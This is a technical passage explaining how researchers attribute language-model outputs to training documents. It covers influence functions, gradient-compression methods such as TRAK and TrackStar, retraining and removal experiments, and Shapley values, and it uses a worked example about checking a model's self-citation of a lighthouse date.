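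Each document has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The last step is to read off what the shift does to the answer. If q is the question together with its answer, the loss on the answer changes by roughly its own gradient multiplied by the shift:

change in the answer's loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The influence score is the part after 1/n. A positive score predicts that removing the document would raise the loss on the answer, which means that the document helped the model to give it. (Some papers use the opposite sign because they calculate the effect of adding weight.)

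A simple example is a model with one parameter, a single guess θ, fitted to the numbers 2, 4 and 9. The loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)², so the average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 5. The gradient of the loss on x is θ − x, which is −4 for the number 9. This gradient rises by 1 whenever θ rises by 1, so H is 1. The formula predicts that removing 9 will change θ by ⅓ × (−4), or −4/3. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

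The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature from all three numbers, and removing one of them takes away a third of that curvature. Dividing −4/3 by the remaining two thirds gives the actual shift, −2. With a million numbers, the error from removing one would almost disappear, but it returns when a large share of the data is removed at once. In the three-number example, adding the separate estimates for 4 and 9 predicts a shift of −1, while removing both moves the guess by −3, from 5 to 2.

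To complete the example, let the "answer" be the number 8, on which the fitted model has a loss of 4.5.

| Number removed | Estimated shift in the guess | Actual shift | Estimated change in the loss on 8 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.00 | +1.50 | −3.00 | −3.38 |
| 4 | +0.33 | +0.50 | −1.00 | −1.38 |
| 9 | −1.33 | −2.00 | +4.00 | +8.00 |

The estimate for 9 is only half the true effect, but the formula still puts the three numbers in the right order. Researchers who test influence estimates on language models mostly compare rankings, because a score can help find the documents that mattered even if it doesn't accurately measure how much they mattered.

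### What the approximations give up

Language models do not meet the derivation's requirement of a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers rarely train a model until it reaches one, and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Adding a small constant to the curvature makes it possible to compute the inverse, but earlier work they cite found that such fixes move the result away from the leave-one-out effect.

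The Hessian is also far too large. It was the number 1 in the example, but for a model with a billion parameters it has a billion billion entries. The simplest solution is to ignore it and multiply the two gradients directly. The score then measures only whether the document and the answer push the parameters in similar directions.

EK-FAC keeps more of the curvature. It treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with a combination of two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. The exact curvature of a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs would take about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two small tables have about 10 million. The method ignores interactions between layers and some of those within a layer. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) used approximations of this kind to compute influence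 for models of up to 52 billion parameters. Earlier work had stopped at hundreds of millions. The 2023 method still had to compute a gradient for every candidate document, which limits how much of the training data it can cover.

TRAK shortens each gradient from millions or billions of numbers to a few thousand, each a random weighted sum of the originals, and estimates the curvature from these compressed gradients. The compression roughly preserves how similar two gradients are, and a researcher can store the compressed gradients once and reuse them for every later question. But it loses some precision, so two unrelated documents may look slightly alike by chance, and in a collection of millions some of these chance matches can rank highly.

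TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, also compresses gradients but corrects them more carefully:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss on the training passage, and the gradient of the loss on the answer.
2. It divides each component by its typical size during training, so that a few very large components do not dominate.
3. It compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers by random sums.
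4. It scales down the components that many passages or many of the test questions share, such as those that reflect how the questions are worded. This takes the place of the inverse Hessian.
5. It scales both gradients to the same length and multiplies them.

The final scaling keeps long, irrelevant passages with large gradients out of the top ranks. In one comparison by Chang and colleagues, run without the curvature correction, the scaling raised the share of questions with a passage stating the fact in the top ten from 1.5 to 39.3 per cent. But a score that ignores the size of the gradient can only rank passages, and no longer predicts how much the loss would change.

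Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods in *LoRIF*, using GPT2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, and about 233,000 training passages. They trained new models on random halves of the data and checked how well each method's scores predicted the results, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking. EK-FAC scored 0.39, TrackStar 0.26 and plain gradient multiplication 0.06. EK-FAC took 20 hours to score 487 test passages. TrackStar took four minutes, but first required storing 575 gigabytes of compressed gradients. The more accurate method usually takes too much computation to run on all of a modern training collection.

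### Stating a fact and moving the answer

Chang and colleagues made the first attempt to trace facts through the whole pretraining corpus of a large model. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages, stored 87 terabytes of compressed gradients, and searched all the passages for the sources of 5,415 facts. Earlier studies had used small models, or searched a sample of their model's pretraining corpus for the sources of fewer than a hundred outputs.

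"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" compares TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and answer, giving rare words more weight. BM25 does not use the language model.

| | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the first passage that states the fact (1 if it always comes first, 0.5 if always second) | 0.687 | 0.338 |
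| Facts with such a passage in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the answer's probability after one more training step on a top-ten passage | 0.83% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but much worse at finding passages that affected the model's prediction. A separate program judged which passages state a fact, and it was wrong about one time in eight, too rarely to explain such a large difference.

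Some of the passages that TrackStar ranked first are clearly related to the answer but don't state it. For the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage is a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The top passage for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died is a biography of a professor with the same first name. Training on such passages may teach the model what kind of answer is likely, or which names go with which countries. Other top passages look like errors, such as a page about a comics podcast for the city where Cadillac began. For facts that appeared in between a hundred and a thousand passages, nearly 40 per cent of the top-ranked passages stated the fact, and roughly another 40 per cent matched at least part of one of the names.

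The last row of the table needs careful reading because its test favours gradient methods. An ordinary training step on a passage moves the parameters a short way against that passage's gradient. To a first approximation, this lowers the answer's loss in proportion to the dot product of the answer's gradient and the passage's gradient, which is the simplest influence score. A method that ranks passages by a refined version of that score therefore has an advantage when the test is one more training step.

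TrackStar's advantage at finding influential passages did not hold up in a smaller experiment either. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia abstracts and had it write 25 sentences. For each sentence, they then trained the model for one more step on the ten passages that each method ranked highest. BM25's passages changed the sentence's probability by 57.0 per cent on average and TrackStar's by 8.9 per cent, barely more than ten random passages (8.8 per cent). They left out the part of TrackStar that adapts to the questions, and they counted falls in probability as well as rises, so this is not a repeat of the earlier test. The model's own sentences were also often close in wording to the training text, which suits keyword search such as BM25. Still, TrackStar's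 advantage seems to depend on the model and the task.

Huang and colleagues grade citations by whether the cited document supports the claim, and keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding supporting documents. A model that learned to cite supporting documents perfectly would often cite a different document from the one with the highest influence score, and both the citation and the score could be correct. For example, a page about another lighthouse on the same coast might do more than the town history to make "1887" likely, if it led the model to expect a date in the 1880s.

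The gap narrowed as Chang and colleagues' models grew and as training progressed. But Ruis and colleagues, in a 2025 study cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential documents in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

### Why scores miss documents that taught the fact

A low score for a supporting document may mean that the model learned the fact elsewhere, or that the score is wrong. With ordinary web text, it is hard to tell which. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by introducing the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, in which a model could only have learned each fact from known documents.

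The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on two kinds of invented fact. In one, a made-up function returns the same made-up value for any number a user gives it. In the other, a rule sends objects to one of two queues depending on one property, such as whether a vehicle has stalled. A language model wrote the function documents in varied styles, such as tutorials and reference pages. The researchers could then vary the number of training documents for each fact from 1 to 50 while keeping everything else the same.

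If N documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them that a method places in its top N. With 50 facts, a random ranking would score about 0.02 for any N. On the function facts, as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods never exceeded 0.35. On the queue rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32.

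Yu and colleagues also added decoy documents that copied the wording of the test questions and gave the same value, but for a different function. These drove TRAK's recall almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout, but the test made that easy because each function's unique name appears in both its documents and the question.

This drop may mean that the scores miss documents that mattered. But with 50 documents per fact, leaving out any one of them may have almost no effect, in which case a low score is correct. Recall still counts that document as a miss because it belongs to the group that taught the fact.

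Yu and colleagues did find a fault in the scores themselves. The usual loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to it. An alternative uses the log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The derivative of the first with respect to p is −1/p, and the derivative of the second is −1/(p(1 − p)), so:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

If a trained model gives "1887" a probability of 0.99 when it processes the town history, the usual gradient on that token is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. As the model learns the date better, the sentence stating it therefore contributes less to the document's score. Chang and colleagues had suspected something similar when TrackStar found fewer fact-stating passages for the most common facts.

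The standard methods then average over the whole document. The function documents were 109 to 170 words long, and only a few of those words give the value. The rest add noise, and surprising but irrelevant words can have much larger gradients than the words that give the value.

To fix this, Yu and colleagues computed the gradients from the log-odds, scored each token separately, and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. In a test of plain gradient multiplication with decoys and 50 documents per fact, recall was 0.01 with the standard score, 0.30 with only the top-ten averaging, 0.35 with only the log-odds, and 1.00 with both. Across six methods, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, with the smallest gain for TrackStar.

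The repaired score can find all the documents that state an invented fact, but keyword search can find nearly all of them too. To test whether the documents that each method ranked highest caused the model's answers, Yu and colleagues used an older collection of facts, removed those documents, and retrained the model. At the largest number of removals, switching TRAK to the log-odds raised the loss of accuracy from 8 to 40 per cent, and making both changes to EK-FAC raised it from 30 to 46 per cent. Scoring only the top tokens made little difference here, so the log-odds are the more dependable part of the repair. All these experiments used fine-tuning and single-token answers, and nobody has yet shown that the gains carry over to pretraining.

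The older scores are a poor reason to call a cited source wrong. Suppose a model could only have learned the date of the lighthouse from a group of 50 documents, and it cites one of them. TRAK in its standard form would probably still leave that document out of its top 50.

### A comparison with 2,550 training runs

Only retraining can establish whether an influence score predicts the effect of removing one document. Li and colleagues retrained models on a very small scale to test LoRIF, a method that compresses stored gradients further so that it can keep more detail. They took 1,024 passages from Wikipedia articles and chose 50 at random. They trained GPT2-small once on all the passages and once without each of the 50, then repeated the procedure with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs (51 × 50).

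For each of 487 test passages, the researchers ranked the 50 removals by how much each had raised the loss and compared this ranking with the one from the influence scores. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores compressed gradients without LoRIF's further compression. If the scores and effects follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.397 means that the scores put two randomly chosen removals in the right order about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

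So the scores contain information about what removal does, but not much about any single pair of documents. The conditions were also favourable, because Li and colleagues averaged both the measured effects and the scores over 50 training runs, while a developer has only one finished model. *Small edits, large models* (2026) used MAGIC, a different method that traces each document's contribution back through the whole training history. The paper warns that estimates from one training order can contain noise that the method's own checks do not reveal.

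LoRIF looked more useful for finding groups of important passages. It can barely order two passages, but it can still place many of the important ones at the top of a long list. Li and colleagues used it to rank all 232,585 passages in a larger corpus for each of ten test passages, then removed some and retrained the model. Removing the 128 highest-ranked passages, about one in 1,800, raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts a text) on the test passage by 0.87. Removing the 128 lowest-ranked passages lowered it by 0.07.

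### Reading a citation against a score

No published study appears to have compared a model's self-citations with influence scores for the same answers. The closest work, *Did the Model Use That?*, compares models' reports with measured influence, but only for information in the prompt.

Until someone runs that comparison, the existing evidence suggests interpreting influence scores with caution. If a model cites the town history for "1887" and the book gets a low score, the book may state the date but have done little to teach it to the model. Or the scoring method may have missed the book's influence, especially if many other documents give the same date. A different method might even rank the book near the top. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ways of scoring training documents on seven fine-tuned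 models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity as judged by a separate model, or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately well in their rankings, while those that used different kinds agreed little, to a degree that depended on the task. When a citation and a score disagree, a researcher therefore first needs to consider whether different scoring methods would agree with each other.

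A rough calculation shows how much the score's quality matters. The assumptions are that half of a model's citations name a document that helped teach it the fact, and that 10 per cent of plausible but wrong titles rank near the top. The first column uses recall figures from the Controlled Attribution Benchmark.

| How often the score ranks a true source near the top | Chance that the citation is right if the document ranks near the top | Chance that it is right if the document does not |
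|---|---|---|
| 90% (TRAK, one document per fact) | 90% | 10% |
| 45% (EK-FAC, 50 documents per fact) | 82% | 38% |
| 10% (TRAK, 50 documents per fact) | 50% | 50% |

With one document per fact, disagreement is strong evidence against the citation. With 50 documents per fact, disagreement from EK-FAC lowers the chance that the citation is correct only from 50 to 38 per cent, and TRAK's result doesn't change that chance. Agreement is more informative than disagreement in the middle row because a mediocre score misses many true sources but, by assumption, rarely ranks a wrong one highly.

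That assumption is weak when a model picks its citations by topic. Anthropic found that for a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts often shared a few words with the output but were otherwise irrelevant. If the model cites the town history because its title contains "Tarvik", and the influence score is high because the text contains "Tarvik", the citation and the score agree even though neither identifies the source of the date. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the influential texts were related to the output more by meaning, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

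A researcher can partly correct for shared words by scoring each document once for "1887" and once for a wrong date such as "1878", then subtracting the second score from the first. Anything in the document that only makes the model more likely to talk about lighthouses, or to answer with a year, should mostly cancel out. Sindlinger and colleagues used such a contrast when they tested scores on filtered training data. Comparing the cited book with uncited documents that give the same date also helps. If the town history scores far above the encyclopedia and the newspaper on this contrast, the model has cited more than just a document that fits its answer.

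The same formula works for the title if one replaces the loss on "1887" with the loss on the title's words, given the question and the date. If different documents score highest for the date and for the title, that would suggest a separately learned association. But these scores could also be misleading, because training on any document that prints the title will tend to make the model more likely to produce it, whether or not the model learned the title from that document.

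## Retraining without the cited document

A developer can also check a citation without an influence score by removing the town history from the training data, retraining the model and asking it for the date of the lighthouse. The answer the model would give after such a change is called the *retraining counterfactual*. If the model no longer answers 1887, the town history was a causal source.

Retraining without the cited document comes closer than any other test to the definition of a causal source, but it is still slightly indirect. Nobody can remove the document from the model that produced the citation, so the developer has to train a second model without it and treat that model as a stand-in for the first.

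### What a second training run costs

Sindlinger and colleagues report that their experiments, including failed runs and the influence scores, took 1,730 GPU-hours, or about 72 days on a single GPU. Their largest model had only 356 million parameters. Developers of the largest models could not repeat the training to check every citation. Researchers therefore use small models, repeat only part of the training, or remove the documents for many facts in the same run.

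Researchers also need a comparison run, since a model trained on less text may do worse whatever the missing text contained. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, although they studied grammar, not facts. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they removed the 60,000 sentences that had the highest influence scores but did not show the pattern. They then trained a new model with the same starting parameters and the same order of text. In a separate run, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

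Removing the influential sentences did more damage than removing the random ones for every pattern and in all five models, by a median of about 12 percentage points. For the five patterns with enough examples, removing them also did more damage than removing 60,000 sentences that did show the pattern.

### Chance differences between runs

Two training runs on the same documents can give different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each run as a random draw from all the models that the data could produce. Removing a document changes the odds of drawing each model, and a researcher has to detect that change from a limited number of runs. Earlier work had found that influence scores were poor predictors of the effect of removing one document, and some researchers took this as a failure of the scores. Mlodozeniec and colleagues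 argue that this leave-one-out effect is so small compared with the random variation between runs that even a good prediction would often look wrong.

The lighthouse shows how many runs a researcher might need. In the earlier example, removing the town history lowered the average probability of "1887" by 0.01, and removing all three documents that state the date lowered it by 0.75. Suppose the probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. A common rule of thumb gives the number of runs of each kind that would detect a difference four times out of five, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance:

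n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

For the town history alone, n is 16 × 25 = 400, so detecting the difference takes 400 runs with the book and 400 without it. For all three documents together, the difference is 15 standard deviations, and one run of each kind would show it clearly.

Scores averaged over many questions vary less. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that three runs differing only in their random seeds had average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 on a range of tasks, although their scores on a grammar test spread over 1.6 points. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new models at each of five sizes and found that training mostly went the same way, apart from some outlying runs. Small effects still take many runs to detect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates that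 its fine-tuning experiments would need about 11 runs of each kind to detect an effect of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points.

Individual answers are much less stable than averages. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated short stretches of pretraining from the same saved model, with the same documents in the same order, and still got different results. They chose multiple-choice questions that the model had just learned to answer in an earlier run. After the repeat, the new models answered only 78 to 90 per cent of these questions correctly, depending on the model and the set of questions. The researchers attribute the differences to the way training divides its calculations among GPUs.

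So between a tenth and a fifth of the answers disappeared even though nobody had removed a document. These were borderline cases, since the model had only just learned them, and well-established facts are probably more stable. But a researcher who counts how many of a model's correct answers survive retraining should expect to lose some by chance.

Averages over many runs can also hide an effect. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more from run to run. A document could similarly make the answer "1887" more consistent across runs without making it more likely on average.

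### Removing the sentences that join two names

The removal experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues covered Wikipedia (4.8 billion tokens) and a 5.6-billion-token sample of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed texts. For each fact, the model ranked an average of about 32 possible answers in each of three differently worded sentences. The researchers counted the fact as learned only if the right answer came first in all three. They considered only *supported* facts, whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appear together in at least ten sentences of the corpus.

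The researchers removed sentences that mention both entities of a learned fact, and sentences that mention only one if that entity appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences. This took out 0.6 per cent of the sentences in Common Corpus and 1.2 per cent of those in Wikipedia. They then trained a new model on what was left of each corpus.

| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Supported facts | 601 | 3,221 |
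| Learned by the first model | 113 (18.8%) | 659 (20.5%) |
| Learned by the retrained model | 91 (15.1%) | 556 (17.3%) |
| Lost after the removal | 52 | 261 |
| Kept | 61 | 398 |
| Gained | 30 | 158 |

After the sentences were removed, accuracy fell by only 3.7 points on Common Corpus and 3.2 points on Wikipedia, but the retrained models lost 46 per cent and 40 per cent of the facts the first models had learned. The fall in accuracy is smaller because it is a share of all supported facts, most of which the first models had never learned, and because gains offset some of the losses. On Wikipedia, the retrained model lost 261 of the 3,221 supported facts (8.1 per cent) and gained 158, a net fall of 103 (3.2 per cent).

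The net fall understates the effect of the removal by an amount that depends on where the gains came from. Sindlinger and colleagues think that removing sentences about Warsaw made the model less likely to give "Warsaw" as a wrong answer to other questions, so that it could answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. If this explains all the gains, the gains have no bearing on the losses, and 261 is the right number for the effect of the removal.

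Chance could also have produced gains, because the two models started from the same parameters but processed the text in different orders. A new order should turn about as many right answers into wrong ones as wrong answers into right ones. If all 158 gains were due to chance, then about 158 of the losses were too, and the removal itself caused the model to lose only about 103 facts, or 16 per cent of those it had learned. The true figure is probably between 16 and 40 per cent. Training a third model on the whole of Wikipedia, in another order, would have narrowed this range.

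Some of the survivals may have occurred because the filters missed relevant sentences. The filters searched for names and known variants of names, so they would miss "It is the capital of Poland" in an article about Warsaw. That sentence names only Poland, which is probably too common for the second filter. By contrast, removal can evidently eliminate an ability when the filter catches the sentences that taught it. The same study removed every sentence containing words like "himself" and "herself", which are easy to find, and accuracy at choosing the right one fell from 75.0 to 49.9 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

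The results also depend on the scoring method. The main score sums the log-probabilities of a sentence's tokens, which favours short answers. When Sindlinger and colleagues corrected for length, the first Wikipedia model got only 7.9 per cent of the supported facts right, and the retrained one got 7.1 per cent. On Common Corpus, the share rose from 7.4 to 8.9 per cent after the removal. With one small model of each kind, the experiment gives good reason to think that models can learn many facts without their most obvious sources, but not a reliable estimate of how many.

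### What the influence scores ranked highly

Sindlinger and colleagues then computed influence scores for the facts that the first model had learned but the retrained model had not. For each fact, they scored the removed sentences and a sample of 5 million others. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact in the Wikipedia model, only 19 per cent contained both entities, while 66 per cent contained just one. Some of the others had relevant wording but not the right names, such as "capital of" in a sentence about a different country. About 22 per cent were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these fragments to the step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

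The sentences with one name may have helped the model, or the scores may only reflect shared words. This removal experiment can't show which is true, because for the less common entities it removed both kinds of sentence at once. To find out, a researcher has to remove each kind in a separate run.

### Rewriting part of a training run

Nadkarni and colleagues did something close to this with OLMo 2 models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models' training data is public in its original order, and so are copies of the models saved during training. The researchers could therefore return to an early copy, change the documents that came next, and repeat only that stretch of training. They targeted facts that the model had first got right at the end of the stretch, and replaced the relevant documents with unrelated ones from later in training. They ran the training five times for each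 version.

One version replaced every document that mentioned both entities, 0.5 to 4.7 per cent of all documents. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model would score by always choosing the most common answer. The other version replaced every document that mentioned either entity, 17 to 44 per cent of all documents, and the models did no better than that baseline on the targeted facts. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either version.

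Documents that mention only one of the two names therefore do seem to contribute, as the influence scores suggested. However, if a name never appears during the whole stretch, the model may get worse at any question that contains it, which could also explain the result. In the first version, a fact that survived may have come from a document that the model processed before the stretch began, since Nadkarni and colleagues left that earlier text unchanged.

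School and exam questions often have no pair of names to look for, so the researchers replaced the 1,000 documents that a keyword search ranked highest for each question. On one set of science questions, this reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 89.8 to 48.3 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the baseline. Replacing documents found by a search that compares meanings instead of words reduced accuracy less, to 59.4 per cent. A large group of documents on the right subject clearly can be a causal source, but a self-citation usually names just one of them.

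### Facts that another language could supply

A model may also keep a fact because it learned the fact in another language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* tests this with a 572-million-parameter English model. The researchers continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian text and removed various parts of that text in different runs. They then tested the models in Persian on 500 facts, each with one right answer and four plausible wrong ones.

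| Persian training text | Share of Persian text removed | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None (English model only) | – | 26.0% |
| Complete | 0 | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both the subject and the object | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Neutral sentences in place of those that name the subject | 8.1% | 28.0% |
| Without a random selection of unrelated sentences | 7.8% | 47.2% |

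The Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points. Removing the sentences that name both halves of a fact cut that gain by about a third, and removing every sentence that names the subject cut it by about two thirds. Removing random sentences did not hurt accuracy, so the losses came from what the missing sentences contained.

After removing every Persian sentence that named the subject of a fact, the researchers compared the model's answers in English and Persian to find out whether English text had supplied the facts it still knew. The model was right in Persian for 39.9 per cent of the facts it knew in English and 24.4 per cent of those it did not. For the original English model, these figures were almost equal, at 27.5 and 24.1 per cent. English text therefore supplied some facts, but not many, and hardly any about people and places it rarely mentions.

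When the researchers removed only the sentences that named both the subject and the object, the model was right in Persian for 30.1 per cent of the facts it did not know in English. They think it had learned these facts from Persian passages that name the two in separate sentences.

The neutral sentences help test a less interesting explanation of the OLMo results, that the models were only missing the names. These sentences put the names back without the facts, so accuracy should have recovered if that explanation were right. It fell further instead, although the sentences' repetitive wording may also have lowered it.

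In the lighthouse example, deleting only the sentence about 1887 from the town history would be too weak a test, because the model might work out the date from other passages in the book. The developer has to remove the whole book, and even then the model could learn the date from a translation of it.

### A direct test of self-citation

None of these experiments asked the models to name a source. Invented facts would make it possible to test citations in the same way, because the researcher would know every document that a fact could have come from. The test could go as follows:

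1. Write several documents for each invented fact, all of which state it equally clearly and equally often. Give them titles at random, so that no title suits the fact better than another.
2. Continue the pretraining of a small model on these documents, and fine-tune it to cite using a separate set of facts. Then ask about each fact, and record the answer and the citation.
3. Choose a fifth of the facts that the model answered correctly with a supporting citation. Remove the cited document for each of them, put unrelated text of the same length in its place, and repeat the training with the same starting parameters and the same order.
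4. Put the cited documents back. For the same facts, remove an uncited document that states the fact equally well, and train again.
5. Train once more on everything, and once more without any of the documents for the chosen facts.
6. Repeat all of this with new seeds, and average the results.

In step 5, the run trained on everything measures how many answers disappear by chance. The run trained without any of the documents checks that the model can't guess the facts. Removing a document must also include removing everything derived from it, such as the practice questions that Huang and colleagues used.

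The table below uses made-up numbers for two models and a set of facts that each appear in two documents. It shows the share of the original answers that each model still gives after retraining. Citation accuracy is 100 per cent for both models because step 3 selects answers with a supporting citation.

| Training data for the new run | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92% | 92% |
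| Without the cited document | 70% | 81% |
| Without the uncited document | 85% | 81% |
| Without both | 5% | 5% |

When Model A is retrained without the document it cites, it loses 22 of every 92 answers it would otherwise have kept. If we assume that removing a document never helps, Model A's causal accuracy is 22/92, or about 24 per cent. When the uncited document is removed instead, it loses only 7 of every 92, or about 8 per cent. Model A would usually have given the answer without the document it cites, but that document is about three times as likely to have been necessary as the uncited one, so its citations do carry information about where it learned the facts.

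Model B has a causal accuracy of 11/92, or about 12 per cent, and the uncited document is necessary just as often. Its citations are therefore no more accurate than a random choice between the two titles. Without the run in step 4, a researcher could mistake that 12 per cent for a weak ability to recall sources, when it only reflects how often any single document was necessary.

The test would need far fewer runs to give an answer about a model's citations in general than about any particular citation. With 20 seeds, the difference between 92 and 70 per cent for one fact has a standard error of about 12 points, so a difference of 22 points could still be chance. Over several hundred facts, most of that error averages out. The number of seeds still matters, because random variation in a run can affect all the facts tested in it. Dai and colleagues had five pairs of runs for each comparison,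 and even when all five differed in the same direction, chance alone would have produced that result one time in 32.

Running each of the five kinds of run with 20 seeds takes 100 runs, but each one repeats only the continual pretraining and fine-tuning of a small model. To test for separately learned associations, a researcher could also add, and then remove, library catalogues that link some of the titles to a fact's subject without stating the fact.

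No published study appears to have run this test. Huang and colleagues did not retrain their models without the cited documents, and *Did the Model Use That?* covers only information in the prompt, which a researcher can remove without retraining. Khalifa and colleagues copied each fact into several documents in one version of the corpus. That version would be a good starting point, since their main experiment had no uncited document to remove.

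## Facts learned from many documents

If several documents in the training data could each have taught the model the same fact, removing the one it cites may change nothing. This *redundancy* would explain why so many facts survived when Sindlinger and colleagues filtered Wikipedia. In the lighthouse example, the town history, the encyclopedia entry and the newspaper piece all give 1887. If any one of them would have been enough to teach the model the date, and the model cites only the town history, it isn't obvious whether that citation is wrong, incomplete or acceptable.

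### Dividing the credit among three documents

Let v(S) be 1 if a model trained on the documents in S and all the unrelated training data answers 1887, and 0 otherwise. Since one document is enough, v is 1 for every set except the empty one. A model trained without the town history still answers 1887 because of the other two documents, so the leave-one-out effect of the town history is 1 − 1 = 0. The encyclopedia entry and the newspaper piece each have an effect of 0 too. The group effect of all three is 1 − 0 = 1.

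The *Shapley value* divides this group effect among the documents. It comes from game theory, where it shares out a payoff among cooperating players, and Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to portions of a model's training data. Imagine that the documents arrive one at a time, in random order, and that the developer trains a new model after each arrival. A document gets credit for whatever change it makes when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. (These orders are imaginary and have nothing to do with the order in which the real model processed the text.)

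Three documents can be added in six orders. If any one of them is enough for the model to learn the fact, the first one added gets all the credit. The town history comes first in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/6, or 1/3. The other two documents have the same value.

Suppose the model learns the date only if at least two of the three documents are present. Removing one document still changes nothing, but removing any two loses the answer. The second document added now gets the credit, so each document's Shapley value is again 1/3. If the model needs all three, each leave-one-out effect is 1, and the three effects add up to 3 although the group effect is still 1. The last document added gets the credit, so each Shapley value is still 1/3.

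| | One document is enough | The model needs two | The model needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one document | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing two documents | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each document | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The Shapley values are the same in every column because the shares must add up to the group effect and interchangeable documents must get equal shares. A developer therefore can't use them to work out how many documents to remove, but can use the *degree of responsibility*, which Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed in *Responsibility and Blame*. It is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the thing in question. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would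 have to switch sides before any remaining vote for the winner became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, it is 1 for each person who voted for the winner. Each lighthouse document's degree of responsibility is 1/3 when one document is enough, 1/2 when the model needs two, and 1 when it needs all three.

Shapley values are more informative when the documents contribute in different ways. Suppose only the town history states the date, but the model could also work it out by combining the harbour notice with the page that dates the harbour's opening. Every leave-one-out effect is 0. The town history gets the credit in four of the six orders and each of the others in one, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The degree of responsibility is 1/2 for all three, since each can be made necessary by removing one other document.

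### When hundreds of documents give the date

Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, derive a general result for interchangeable training examples. They assume that the data falls into groups of m examples, that the model learns everything in a group from any one of its examples, and that missing a whole group carries a fixed penalty. If m is at least 2, every leave-one-out value is zero, because removing one example leaves another from the same group. The Shapley value is the penalty divided by m, because an example gets credit only when it comes first in its group in a random ordering, which happens one time in m. For the lighthouse, the model depends on the whole group equally however many documents there are, but each document's share is 1/3 with three documents, 0.02 with 50, and 0.001 with a thousand.

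Bai and Zhi state that none of their assumptions holds literally on real data, and they tested their theory mostly on image features. A language model may well need to process a fact more than once to learn it. But even if the model needs some fixed number of the m lighthouse documents, each document still gets a credit of 1/m, and its leave-one-out effect is still zero unless the model needs all m.

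With real training, the effects would usually be small rather than exactly zero. Suppose each document independently has a one-in-two chance of teaching the model the date. With three documents, the average leave-one-out effect is 0.125 and the Shapley value is about 0.29. With ten, they are about 0.001 and 0.10. As the number of documents grows, the effect of removing one therefore shrinks much faster than that document's share of the credit.

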